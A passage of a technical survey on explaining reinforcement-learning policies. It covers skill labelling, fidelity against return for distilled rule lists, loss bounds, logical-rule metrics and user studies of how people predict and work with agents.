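The formula includes the goal, but the model also receives the situation s, which may be enough to determine the action. Suppose a household agent states the goal "find the mug" and then opens a cupboard. The text is the same whether the agent opened the cupboard because of that goal or would have opened it under any goal.

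Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to name skills that the agent has discovered. In their Office World example, an agent fetches and delivers coffee and mail. A person supplies four true-or-false facts: the agent has coffee, it has mail, it has delivered coffee, and it has delivered mail. The method then works as follows:

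1. The agent explores at random until one of the facts changes. The facts before and after the change define a new skill.
2. A neural network learns to bring about that change, with a bonus each time it succeeds.
3. The language model receives the facts before and after, together with the previous skill's label, and writes a label for the new skill.
4. If the skill succeeds often enough, the agent stores it in a library under that label.
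5. A conventional planning program strings skills together into a plan, using the facts that each skill requires and changes.

A change in the facts from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0) means that the agent had coffee and then delivered it. The language model labels this skill "act(coffee, office)". The prompt allows nine possible labels, which combine three starting points with three end points. Yao and colleagues report that the system learned from less data and transferred better between tasks than earlier methods, both in Office World and in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

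The label has little effect on the agent's behaviour, because the planner uses the facts and the skill's network learns from the bonus for changing them. If the language model had labelled the coffee delivery "act(mail, office)", the agent would still have delivered the coffee. The label matters only when the agent discovers a new skill and looks in the library for an old one with the same label. The agent then keeps whichever of the two is more accurate, which should filter out most mistakes.

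Such a label can still be a good description, because the model derives it from a change that actually took place. But it can be incomplete. If an agent carrying coffee and mail delivered only the coffee, the label would still be "act(coffee, office)", with no mention of the mail.

### Testing whether a name fits

A reader can check the name of a mode in the parking policy against its speed and steering, which are written in the policy's text. When a network carries out the skill, the name needs testing, because it may have no effect on the actions or may lead to actions that don't match it.

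Swapping the stated goal, for example from "find blue" to "find red" in Minecraft, tests whether it affects the agent's actions. The test needs situations where the two goals call for different actions, since "find the mug" and "find the lamp" may both begin with leaving the room. If the action rarely changes even in those situations, the stated goal doesn't control it.

Testing for a match requires a separate check of the outcome, such as the yes-or-no function that Jiang and colleagues used. In one experiment, they trained the lower level without any instructions that had the word "red" in their first half, then tested it on instructions that did. It satisfied 8.1 of these new instructions per episode, compared with 20.1 of the training instructions and 0.2 for random actions. The agent had learned something about how the words combine, but it was much less reliable on new combinations,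 even though a reader would find them just as clear.

Skills can also be tested in a new order. Andreas and colleagues kept two four-step tasks out of training, then ran the existing networks in the order each task's list required. The agent completed these tasks 77% of the time without further training, compared with 89% for the tasks it had practised. If the "get wood" network had been doing part of the next skill's work, changing the next skill should have caused more failures. However, two tasks are a small sample, and the agent could still reach the goal if a skill did something unnecessary.

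Running each skill alone, as Wen and colleagues did, is useful when the skills have no names yet. But a skill that the tree normally uses late in the task may do something different at the beginning. Starting each skill from the situations in which the tree chooses it, and trying the other skills from the same situations, would be more informative. Suppose skill 7 opens the microwave in 80% of these trials. "Open the microwave" is a good name for it if the other skills do so 10% of the time, but a poor one if they do so 75% of the time.

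## Checking that the explanation matches the policy

Rules can misdescribe a policy, just as a name can misdescribe a skill. Rules that imitate the network poorly mislead people who use them to understand it, but people who run the rules in place of the network risk only a lower return.

### Agreement and return

The first use calls for a measure of performance, the return that the rules earn when they control the agent. The second calls for a measure of *fidelity*, how closely the rules' predicted actions match the policy's. For discrete actions, fidelity is usually the share of situations in which the two choose the same action. The remaining share is the *disagreement rate*,

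ε = Σ d(s), over all situations s where the rules and the network choose different actions.

Here d(s) is the share of time the network spends in situation s, with later visits discounted. For continuous actions such as forces, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead used the average squared difference between the two actions.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on explanations in general, points out that measures of faithfulness differ in what they compare, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores. As a result, two measures can rank the same explanations differently.

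A high fidelity score can also be trivial. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees and regression models to networks that play Atari games. In their recordings of Ms. Pac-Man, one network took the same action every time. The rule "always take that action" would have 100% fidelity on those recordings without explaining why the network takes it. A fidelity score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for always guessing the most common action.

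Even a fidelity well above that baseline does not guarantee a good return. Garrido-Merchán's nine-rule list for cart-pole agreed with its network in about 90% of situations but scored less than half as much. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so 90% agreement can mean 50 wrong pushes, and a few in a row can tip the pole over.

Errors also build up when the rules take the agent into situations the network never reaches. Garrido-Merchán found this in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land softly. He first fitted rules only to recordings of the network. More detailed rules agreed more with the network in the situations it had reached, but the lander crashed at every level of detail, with returns between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the network. When he used DAgger, which adds the situations the rules reach to the training data, the return of the most detailed rules rose to 155.

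*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a milder case. A decision tree chose forces close to those of a network balancing a pole on a cart when both were compared on recorded situations. But when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, while the network pushed smoothly.

How often an explanatory model agrees with a network does not always indicate how well the model plays. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a regression model agreed with a Ms. Pac-Man network 82.9% of the time but played badly, while a decision tree agreed with a Road Runner network only 54.7% of the time but played better than the network did.

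Two agents can choose different actions and still earn the same return. If the key is three squares to the left and three squares up, an agent can go left first or up first, and both routes take six steps. This is probably why Garrido-Merchán's rule list for the Farama Foundation's key-and-door task performed about as well as the trees with relational features, although the rule list matched the network in 90.7% of situations and the trees matched it in about 98.7%.

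### The worst-case bound

If the rules are going to replace the network, one would like to calculate from the disagreement rate how much return they could lose. Garrido-Merchán proves that

J(network) − J(rules) ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²,

where J is the expected return, R is the largest possible reward in one step, positive or negative, and γ is the discount factor.

The bound is the largest loss in return from a single wrong action multiplied by the discounted number of wrong actions. With rewards between −R and R, every return lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so a single wrong action can reduce the return by at most the difference, 2R/(1 − γ). The discounted number of wrong actions is ε/(1 − γ), because the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ).

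Suppose that R = 1, γ = 0.99 and the rules disagree with the network 1% of the time. The bound is then

2 × 1 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 200.

But with these values, the bound is uninformative, because all returns lie between −100 and 100 and no policy could lose more than 200 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the rules would have to disagree with the network no more than once in 200,000 steps.

The bound is this loose because it counts every disagreement as the worst possible mistake, whereas most wrong moves in the key-and-door task waste only a step or two.

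### Counting what each disagreement costs

Garrido-Merchán's sharper bound uses the actual cost of each disagreement. For a situation s where the rules and the network differ, let

A(s) = Q(s, network's action) − V(s).

V(s) is the return from following the rules, and Q is the return from taking the network's action once and following the rules after that. A positive A means that the network's action was better. The difference in return is then exactly

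J(network) − J(rules) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) A(s),

where the sum runs over the situations in which they disagree. Replacing each A(s) with its absolute value gives an upper limit on the size of the difference in either direction.

Suppose the rules disagree with the network 1% of the time and each disagreement lowers the expected return by 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the new bound is 100 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, compared with 200 for the old bound. VIPER's weights draw on the same idea, but they measure the loss from the worst available action rather than from the action the student picks when it disagrees with the teacher.

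Garrido-Merchán calculated both bounds for his small version of the key-and-door task. He trained fifteen networks until they solved the task from at least 95% of starting positions, and stopped training another fifteen early. The table shows averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarter of the results.

| Networks | Rules | Disagreement rate | Worst-case bound | Sharper bound | Actual difference |
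|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | As extracted | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Stopped early | As extracted | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| Stopped early | After editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For the fully trained networks, the sharper bound was lower by a median factor of about 13,700, and it equalled the actual difference. The two were equal because, in all fifteen runs, the network's action was never better than the rules' action where they disagreed. The differences in value between the actions therefore all had the same sign, and taking their absolute values did not raise the bound. The actual difference of 0.073 was a gain for the rules over the network they imitated. For the rules extracted from the networks that stopped early, gains and losses partly cancelled in the actual difference but not in the bound, so the bound was about twice as large.

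The improvement has limited practical use as a guarantee, because calculating A(s) requires a complete model of the environment and the exact value of the rules in every situation. Anyone who has these can calculate the difference between the two returns directly. The breakdown is more useful for finding which disagreements matter. Larger tasks would require sampling instead of exact calculation, which would add statistical uncertainty.

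Checking the rules also requires choosing which version of the policy to compare them with. During training, these networks sample each action according to its probability, but the rules imitate a version that always takes the most probable action. The two versions can behave very differently, so rules that match one may describe the other poorly. After the shortened training, the sampling version earned a return of about 0.71, while the version the rules imitated earned about 0.24.

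Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, ran into a related problem when combining the rules of eight agents for Acrobot. Liu had collected the rules from randomly chosen actions but tested them in agents that always took the most probable action. In that test, following the rule with the highest confidence worked worse than following a random rule. When Liu collected the rules again from the most probable actions, following the rule with the highest confidence worked better.

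### Rules that outperform the network

In a further stage, Garrido-Merchán's method edits the rule list by adding a rule, deleting one or changing the order. It keeps an edit only if the exact return rises by a set margin, and stops when no single edit meets that condition. The return can therefore never fall, though the final list may not be the best possible.

For the fully trained networks, the algorithm found nothing to improve because the six extracted rules already earned 0.8122, the highest return possible on this task. For the networks whose training stopped early, the extracted rules earned about 0.60 and did worse than the random version of the network in ten of fifteen runs. After at most two edits, they reached 0.8122 in fourteen runs and 0.8108 in the other. (According to the paper's abstract, they reached the optimum every time.) The edited rules outperformed the random version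 of the network in all fifteen runs, by about 0.10 on average.

The edited rules are a good policy but no longer explain the network. Garrido-Merchán calls the result "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". The rules matched the network's most probable action only about 71% of the time. They also solved the task from every starting position, while the network failed from about 30% of them when it always took its most probable action. Someone who used the rules to predict the network would wrongly expect it to succeed every time.

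The rules already disagreed with the network 29.2% of the time before they were edited, so editing was not the main reason for the low fidelity. The problem also affects fully trained networks. The rules extracted from them disagreed with them only 5% of the time, but in those cases the network's choice was no better than the rules' choice and sometimes worse. A short list of rules tends to leave out a network's irregular mistakes, which are often what an inspector is looking for. An inspector could find these mistakes by running both policies and listing where they disagree, but not by reading the rules alone.

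The readable form made the rules easier to repair. Garrido-Merchán gave the language model Claude three of the weaker lists. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent standing there without the key got stuck. It proposed four new rules across the three lists, and the algorithm accepted all of them after checking the return. All three lists reached the optimum in one or two edits, whereas the automatic search had needed to evaluate 65, 98 and 57 candidates. The experiment was small, and it found a fault in the rules. Only a test of the network can show whether the network got stuck in the same place.

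### Running a textual explanation

An explanation in plain language is harder to check because it doesn't choose actions. Terra and colleagues solved this by turning the text back into rules and using them to control the agent.

The conversion works as follows:

1. Collect the conditions that the explanations give for each action.
2. Give each pair of condition and action a weight, the share of recorded situations meeting the condition in which the agent took that action.
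3. In a new situation, find the conditions that hold and take the action with the largest total weight.
4. If no condition holds, use the one whose typical values are closest to the current situation.

Terra and colleagues compared the resulting rules with 10,000 recorded steps of each trained agent, then ran the rules for ten episodes on each of three control tasks. In cart-pole, the rules chose the recorded action 73% of the time but earned only 17% of the highest score. Choosing the boundary between "low" and "high" more carefully raised agreement with the recorded actions from 72.4% to 74.0% but lowered the score from 20% to 15%.

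The rules did better in Mountain Car. With five levels per feature, they matched the agent 91.6% of the time and used 69% of the time limit on average, so they reached the top of the hill in at least some episodes. Adjusting the boundaries to improve fidelity raised agreement to 93.7% and reduced the average time used to 63% of the limit.

The antenna agents worked in a simulated network with seven base stations and could change the tilt by one degree at a time. The reward depended on signal strength and quality and was at most 1 per step.

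| Policy | Accuracy | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.554 |
| Clustering, two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| Clustering, six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 0.505 |
| Clustering, six levels | 78.9% | 0.497 |

The least accurate rule set earned the most reward. Terra and colleagues therefore recommend six levels for explaining the network and two for replacing it. However, the differences in reward are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

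This test can show that an explanation is too inaccurate to act on, but it cannot show that a person would predict correctly from the same text. The rules settle conflicts with exact weights and fill gaps by calculating distances, whereas a reader would have to guess.

### Measures for logical rules

A single fidelity score can hide large differences between actions. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, proposed measures that treat each action separately. They first record an agent's behaviour and describe each situation with predicates that a person has chosen. A learning program then searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits the recordings. They apply four measures to these rules:

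- The *activation rate* of an action is the share of the times the agent took it in which the rules also implied it.
- *Feature coverage* is the share of all the conditions in the rules that mention a given feature.
- *Syntactic distance* is the extent to which two rule sets differ in their conditions for the same action.
- *Semantic distance* is the extent to which two rule sets imply different actions in the same situations.

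Both distances are one minus the overlap, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set.

In their main experiment, Veronese and colleagues trained two agents to carry shelves around a simulated warehouse on an 11-by-10 grid, and repeated the training ten times. The overall activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so by this measure even the final rules did not account for most of what the agents did. The result may be even weaker than this, because the researchers define the overall rate as a sum over the four actions rather than an average.

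The rate rose mainly for the "load" action, which picks up or puts down a shelf, and hardly at all for movement. An agent can often reach the same place by different moves, so its movements are harder to capture in rules. The rules for loading also held up best in tests on larger warehouses.

A plausible rule can be misleading. Under one learned rule, an agent turns right when it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point lies to the east. Veronese and colleagues give this as an example of a rule that seems high-quality, but they later describe the rules for turning right as less reliable because of their low activation rate.

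The activation rate does not penalise rules for implying actions that the agent didn't take. A rule set that implied all four actions in every situation would score 100% for each action without helping to predict what the agent would do. A complete check must also measure how often the agent takes an action when the rules imply it.

The two distances do not always change together. As the warehouse agents trained, their rules implied increasingly similar actions but stayed about as different in wording. Liu found that independently trained agents can have similar rules but behave differently. Their rules had an overlap of 0.56, but the agents agreed in only 51.4% of new situations, which was no better than chance. The similarity of two agents' rules is therefore not evidence of how similarly the agents behave.

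### Checking a hierarchical policy

A hierarchical policy needs a separate check at each level. In SkillTree, the tree would have a fidelity of 100% for the choice of skill, because the tree makes that choice, but this figure would not cover the network that moves the robot arm.

If someone uses the same tree to explain the soft tree it came from, the explanation leaves out the soft tree's failures, because Wen and colleagues fitted the tree only to successful runs. Fitting it this way helped it outperform the soft tree on the CALVIN tasks.

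Two agents can pursue the same sub-task with different moves. For example, both may be fetching the key while one goes left first and the other goes up. Their agreement is 100% when measured by sub-task but could be close to zero when measured by move. The right measure depends on what the explanation is supposed to predict. "Get the key" predicts an outcome, so the test is whether the agent ends up with the key.

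Errors at the upper level are rarer but can do more harm. Suppose that each skill runs for ten steps and an explanation disagrees with the policy on 5% of skill choices. Each wrong prediction can then make the next ten predicted moves wrong. Measuring how much each wrong choice hurts performance, as Garrido-Merchán does for single actions, would separate a harmless change in the order of sub-tasks from a choice that makes the whole task fail.

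His own rules also have a lower level, the path search that carries out "go towards the key". The search is ordinary code, so a person can inspect it and work out the next move, which is not possible when a trained network carries out the skill.

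## Whether people can use these explanations

An explanation can match a policy exactly and still leave its reader unable to predict what the agent will do. Neither Verma et al. nor Shu et al. asked anyone to read the policies they produced.

Most other work lacks such a test too. Only five of the 13 methods in Puiutta and Veith's 2020 survey had been tested with users, and none of those five writes the policy as rules or a program. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, or 23%. The two surveys selected papers differently, so the lower share doesn't mean that user studies have become rarer. *Scheduling That Speaks*, from 2026, leaves user studies to future work.

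Existing studies measure different outcomes. People may like an explanation but be unable to use it to predict the agent's behavior, and they may predict that behavior well without working any better with the agent.

### Size and effort

Researchers who don't test people usually measure a policy's size instead, but each common measure is incomplete. Counting nodes overstates the work of following one decision. VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong has 385 end points, but if the tree were balanced, no move would take more than nine tests to trace. Depth understates the work of learning the whole policy, since a tree with only nine tests per move can still have hundreds of paths. Counting rules gives the first and last rules of a decision list equal weight, although a reader has to rule out every earlier rule before applying the last. Counting parameters ignores what the reader has to do with them,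 even though multiplying two decimals is much harder than comparing them.

None of these measures depends on whether the reader understands the terms. A tree that tests "feature 13" is the same size as one that tests the distance to the nearest ghost.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to make such measurements more systematic in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They start from *simulatability*, a person's ability to work through a model, and follow Zachary Lipton in separating the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. They estimate the effort for one action by how long a computer takes to choose it, and the effort of reading the policy by its size in bytes.

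These numbers mean little if one policy runs on optimised matrix software and another doesn't. Kohler and colleagues therefore *unfold* every policy into plain Python that spells out each operation and runs them one at a time. A linear policy for Mountain Car, for example, unfolds into three formulas, one per action. The first is

0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575,

and the program takes the action with the highest result. A person doing this by hand would need six multiplications for every move.

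The researchers distilled trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, which were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees or small neural networks. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind scored almost the same whatever their size, which contradicts user studies that found model size mattered. After unfolding, the choice of measure could reverse the ranking of trees and networks, because ordinary trees took less time per action than neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

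The best kind of policy varied by game. A small network offered the best trade-off between readability and return on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. On Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state, none of the distilled policies solved the game.

Kohler and colleagues did not run a user study. They support their measures by noting that the results agree with earlier user studies of classifiers, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. But a computer multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them, so running time probably understates how much harder formulas are for a person. Measuring size in bytes also penalises clear names, because replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" makes the program longer.

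### Tracing a decision and predicting one

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five situations, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both significantly higher.

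The network was a simplified version, with each weight reduced to one of two values to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. However, the published results cover only ratings and times, not how many predictions were correct.

A correct answer in such a test may only show that someone can follow instructions. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man would choose in four situations. The tree tests features that a neural network computes from the screen, and these features have no known meaning. A participant can correctly check whether feature 13 is at most 0.81 and learn nothing about pellets or ghosts. Putting the tree into words doesn't help, because the words refer to the same features. A language model's explanation in one example was that the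 agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs.

The study has other weaknesses. It did not compare the tree with any other explanation, and it presents the results only as charts. The printed tree stops after three tests per path for legibility, but the paper's scores are for the full tree. The four questions list values of up to about 24,500 for features 2, 4 and 12, which don't fit the printed tree, which starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81, so participants may have worked from a different version.

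People can remember a very short policy. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), participants memorised a rule for moving through a 20-by-20 maze: go up if the vertical position is below 10, otherwise go down, and stay put if the way is blocked. When the researchers later asked them to predict an action, 98% answered correctly. This was a single recall question, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy would fall as the policy got longer.

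Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested how well people could predict an agent's behavior while it worked. In their first study, 48 people watched Minecraft sessions in which an agent collected and crafted materials for a person building a house. Each participant watched about ten minutes with no explanation, ten with a short phrase describing the agent's current decision, and ten with the agent's decision trees, with the current path highlighted. The researchers interrupted every two minutes with multiple-choice questions, some of them about what the agent would do next, what it would do if conditions were different, or what would have to change for it to do something more useful.

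Both the phrase and the trees improved people's understanding of the agent's current decision, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions compared with no explanation. The phrase contained the same information as the end point of the tree, so the trees' advantage presumably came from showing people the conditions that led there.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing named sub-tasks with rules, because a phrase about the agent's current activity is much like "find blue" in Shu and colleagues' agent. The result fits the key-and-door example, where someone who knows only the names of the sub-tasks can't tell when the agent will skip one. But the researchers wrote the trees by hand, with only four end points each, and a tree with hundreds might not help at all.

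Explanations made of tasks can also help if they include the order of the tasks. Boggess and colleagues use a diagram to summarise what a team of agents did. Each box names a task and the agents that completed it, and an arrow means one task came before another. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. In two user studies, the diagrams and the system's written answers significantly improved people's answers to questions about the agents and raised their ratings of understanding and satisfaction. These explanations are about when agents complete tasks, so the result doesn't extend to predicting single moves.

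### Working with the agent

Better predictions should make people better teammates, and Paleja and colleagues tested this in a second study. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience each built a house of 89 objects three times with the agent's help. They did this once with no explanation, once with the phrase and once with the tree, in random order. They believed they were playing with three different agents, but the policy was always the same.

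The researchers also timed everyone building the house alone. The times fell into two clusters, so they called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The table shows the results of both studies relative to giving no explanation.

| Outcome | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the current decision | Better | Better |
| Predicting the agent | No significant change | Better |
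| Novices' building time | Shorter | No significant change |
| Experts' building time | Longer (both displays combined) | Longer (both displays combined) |
| Ratings of the agent | Closer to the participant | Closer, more intelligent, a better teammate |

The display that improved prediction therefore didn't improve performance. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading takes attention away from building. Glancing at a phrase helped novices enough to make up for this, but reading a tree didn't. Experts could probably anticipate a cooperative agent anyway, so the display mostly distracted them.

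Another result supports this account. The agent had one tree for guessing what the person was doing and another for choosing its own action. Experts who saw only the second tree finished faster than experts who saw both.

The groups were small, and the researchers formed them after looking at the building times, so the exact pattern may not appear in a larger study. The participants also had to build and read at the same time. An engineer looking for a fault in a recorded run doesn't have to do both at once, so a full tree may be much more useful for that task.

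### What people prefer

In the house-building study, novices and experts gave similar ratings. Experts therefore seem to have preferred the agent that showed its tree to the one that showed nothing, even though explanations slowed them down. A satisfaction survey alone would have made the tree seem successful.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, measured only preferences. They showed 82 people example explanations for an agent that has to cross a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The explanations came in pairs, and participants chose the one that helped them more to understand the agent. Afterwards they said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations of the policy over explanations of single actions, and explanations with plenty of information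 over brief ones.

Puiutta and Veith cite this finding as evidence that people prefer global explanations to local ones. That goes further than the study, because its "policy" explanations described only the agent's next several moves from its current situation, what it would encounter, and the good and bad results, rather than the whole policy. For the key-and-door agent, such an explanation would be "I will fetch the key and then open the door, which lets me reach the goal", rather than the list of four rules.

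The finding is therefore better evidence for explaining a longer stretch of behaviour than for explaining everything at once. An explanation of one action could satisfy the same preference if it also included the current sub-task and the agent's expected next actions.

Van der Waa and colleagues also warn that the task was so simple that participants may have found explanations of single actions trivial. People might care much more about a single action if the agent had just done something strange, such as walking away from the goal. Participants also didn't have to predict anything, so the explanations they preferred may not have been the more informative ones.

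### Replacing people with measurements

The practical case for size measures is strong. Kohler and colleagues point out that user studies are expensive, need varied participants and raise ethical questions, and that the results are specific to the users, the task and the definition of interpretability. Volunteers could not have read 40,000 policies, and no user study is needed to show that a tree with thousands of nodes is too long to read.

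A policy's small size is much weaker evidence that people will understand it. The trees in the Minecraft studies were tiny by any measure, and they improved people's predictions but did not make anyone build faster. A policy's size is also the same for every reader, even though the short phrase helped novices and explanations slowed experts down. When running time and size in bytes rank policies differently, only a study with people can show which measure matters for a given purpose.

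A language model can consider features that a byte count misses, such as whether the names in a program make sense. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used language models to judge ORCAID's rules. According to Kohler and colleagues, Bashir and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to explain a program and score the program by the model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. Kohler and colleagues object that this is too slow for large experiments.

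As with ORCAID's judges, a language model's success at predicting an agent's actions from an explanation is weak evidence that a person would succeed. But if a capable model can't predict the actions, a person probably can't either, so researchers could discard the explanation before recruiting anyone. Before relying on models instead of people, researchers would have to give both the same policies and the same new situations, and check that people predict best from the policies the models rate highest.

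Saulières describes a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that separates tests with experts on a real task, tests with lay people, and measurements that involve no people. The user studies by Silva, Qian, Paleja, van der Waa and their colleagues all used games or toy problems, which is a related limitation. These studies are more direct evidence of whether people can use an explanation than a byte count is, but an engineer deciding whether to trust a controller has a different task from someone tracing a cart-pole tree in an online questionnaire.
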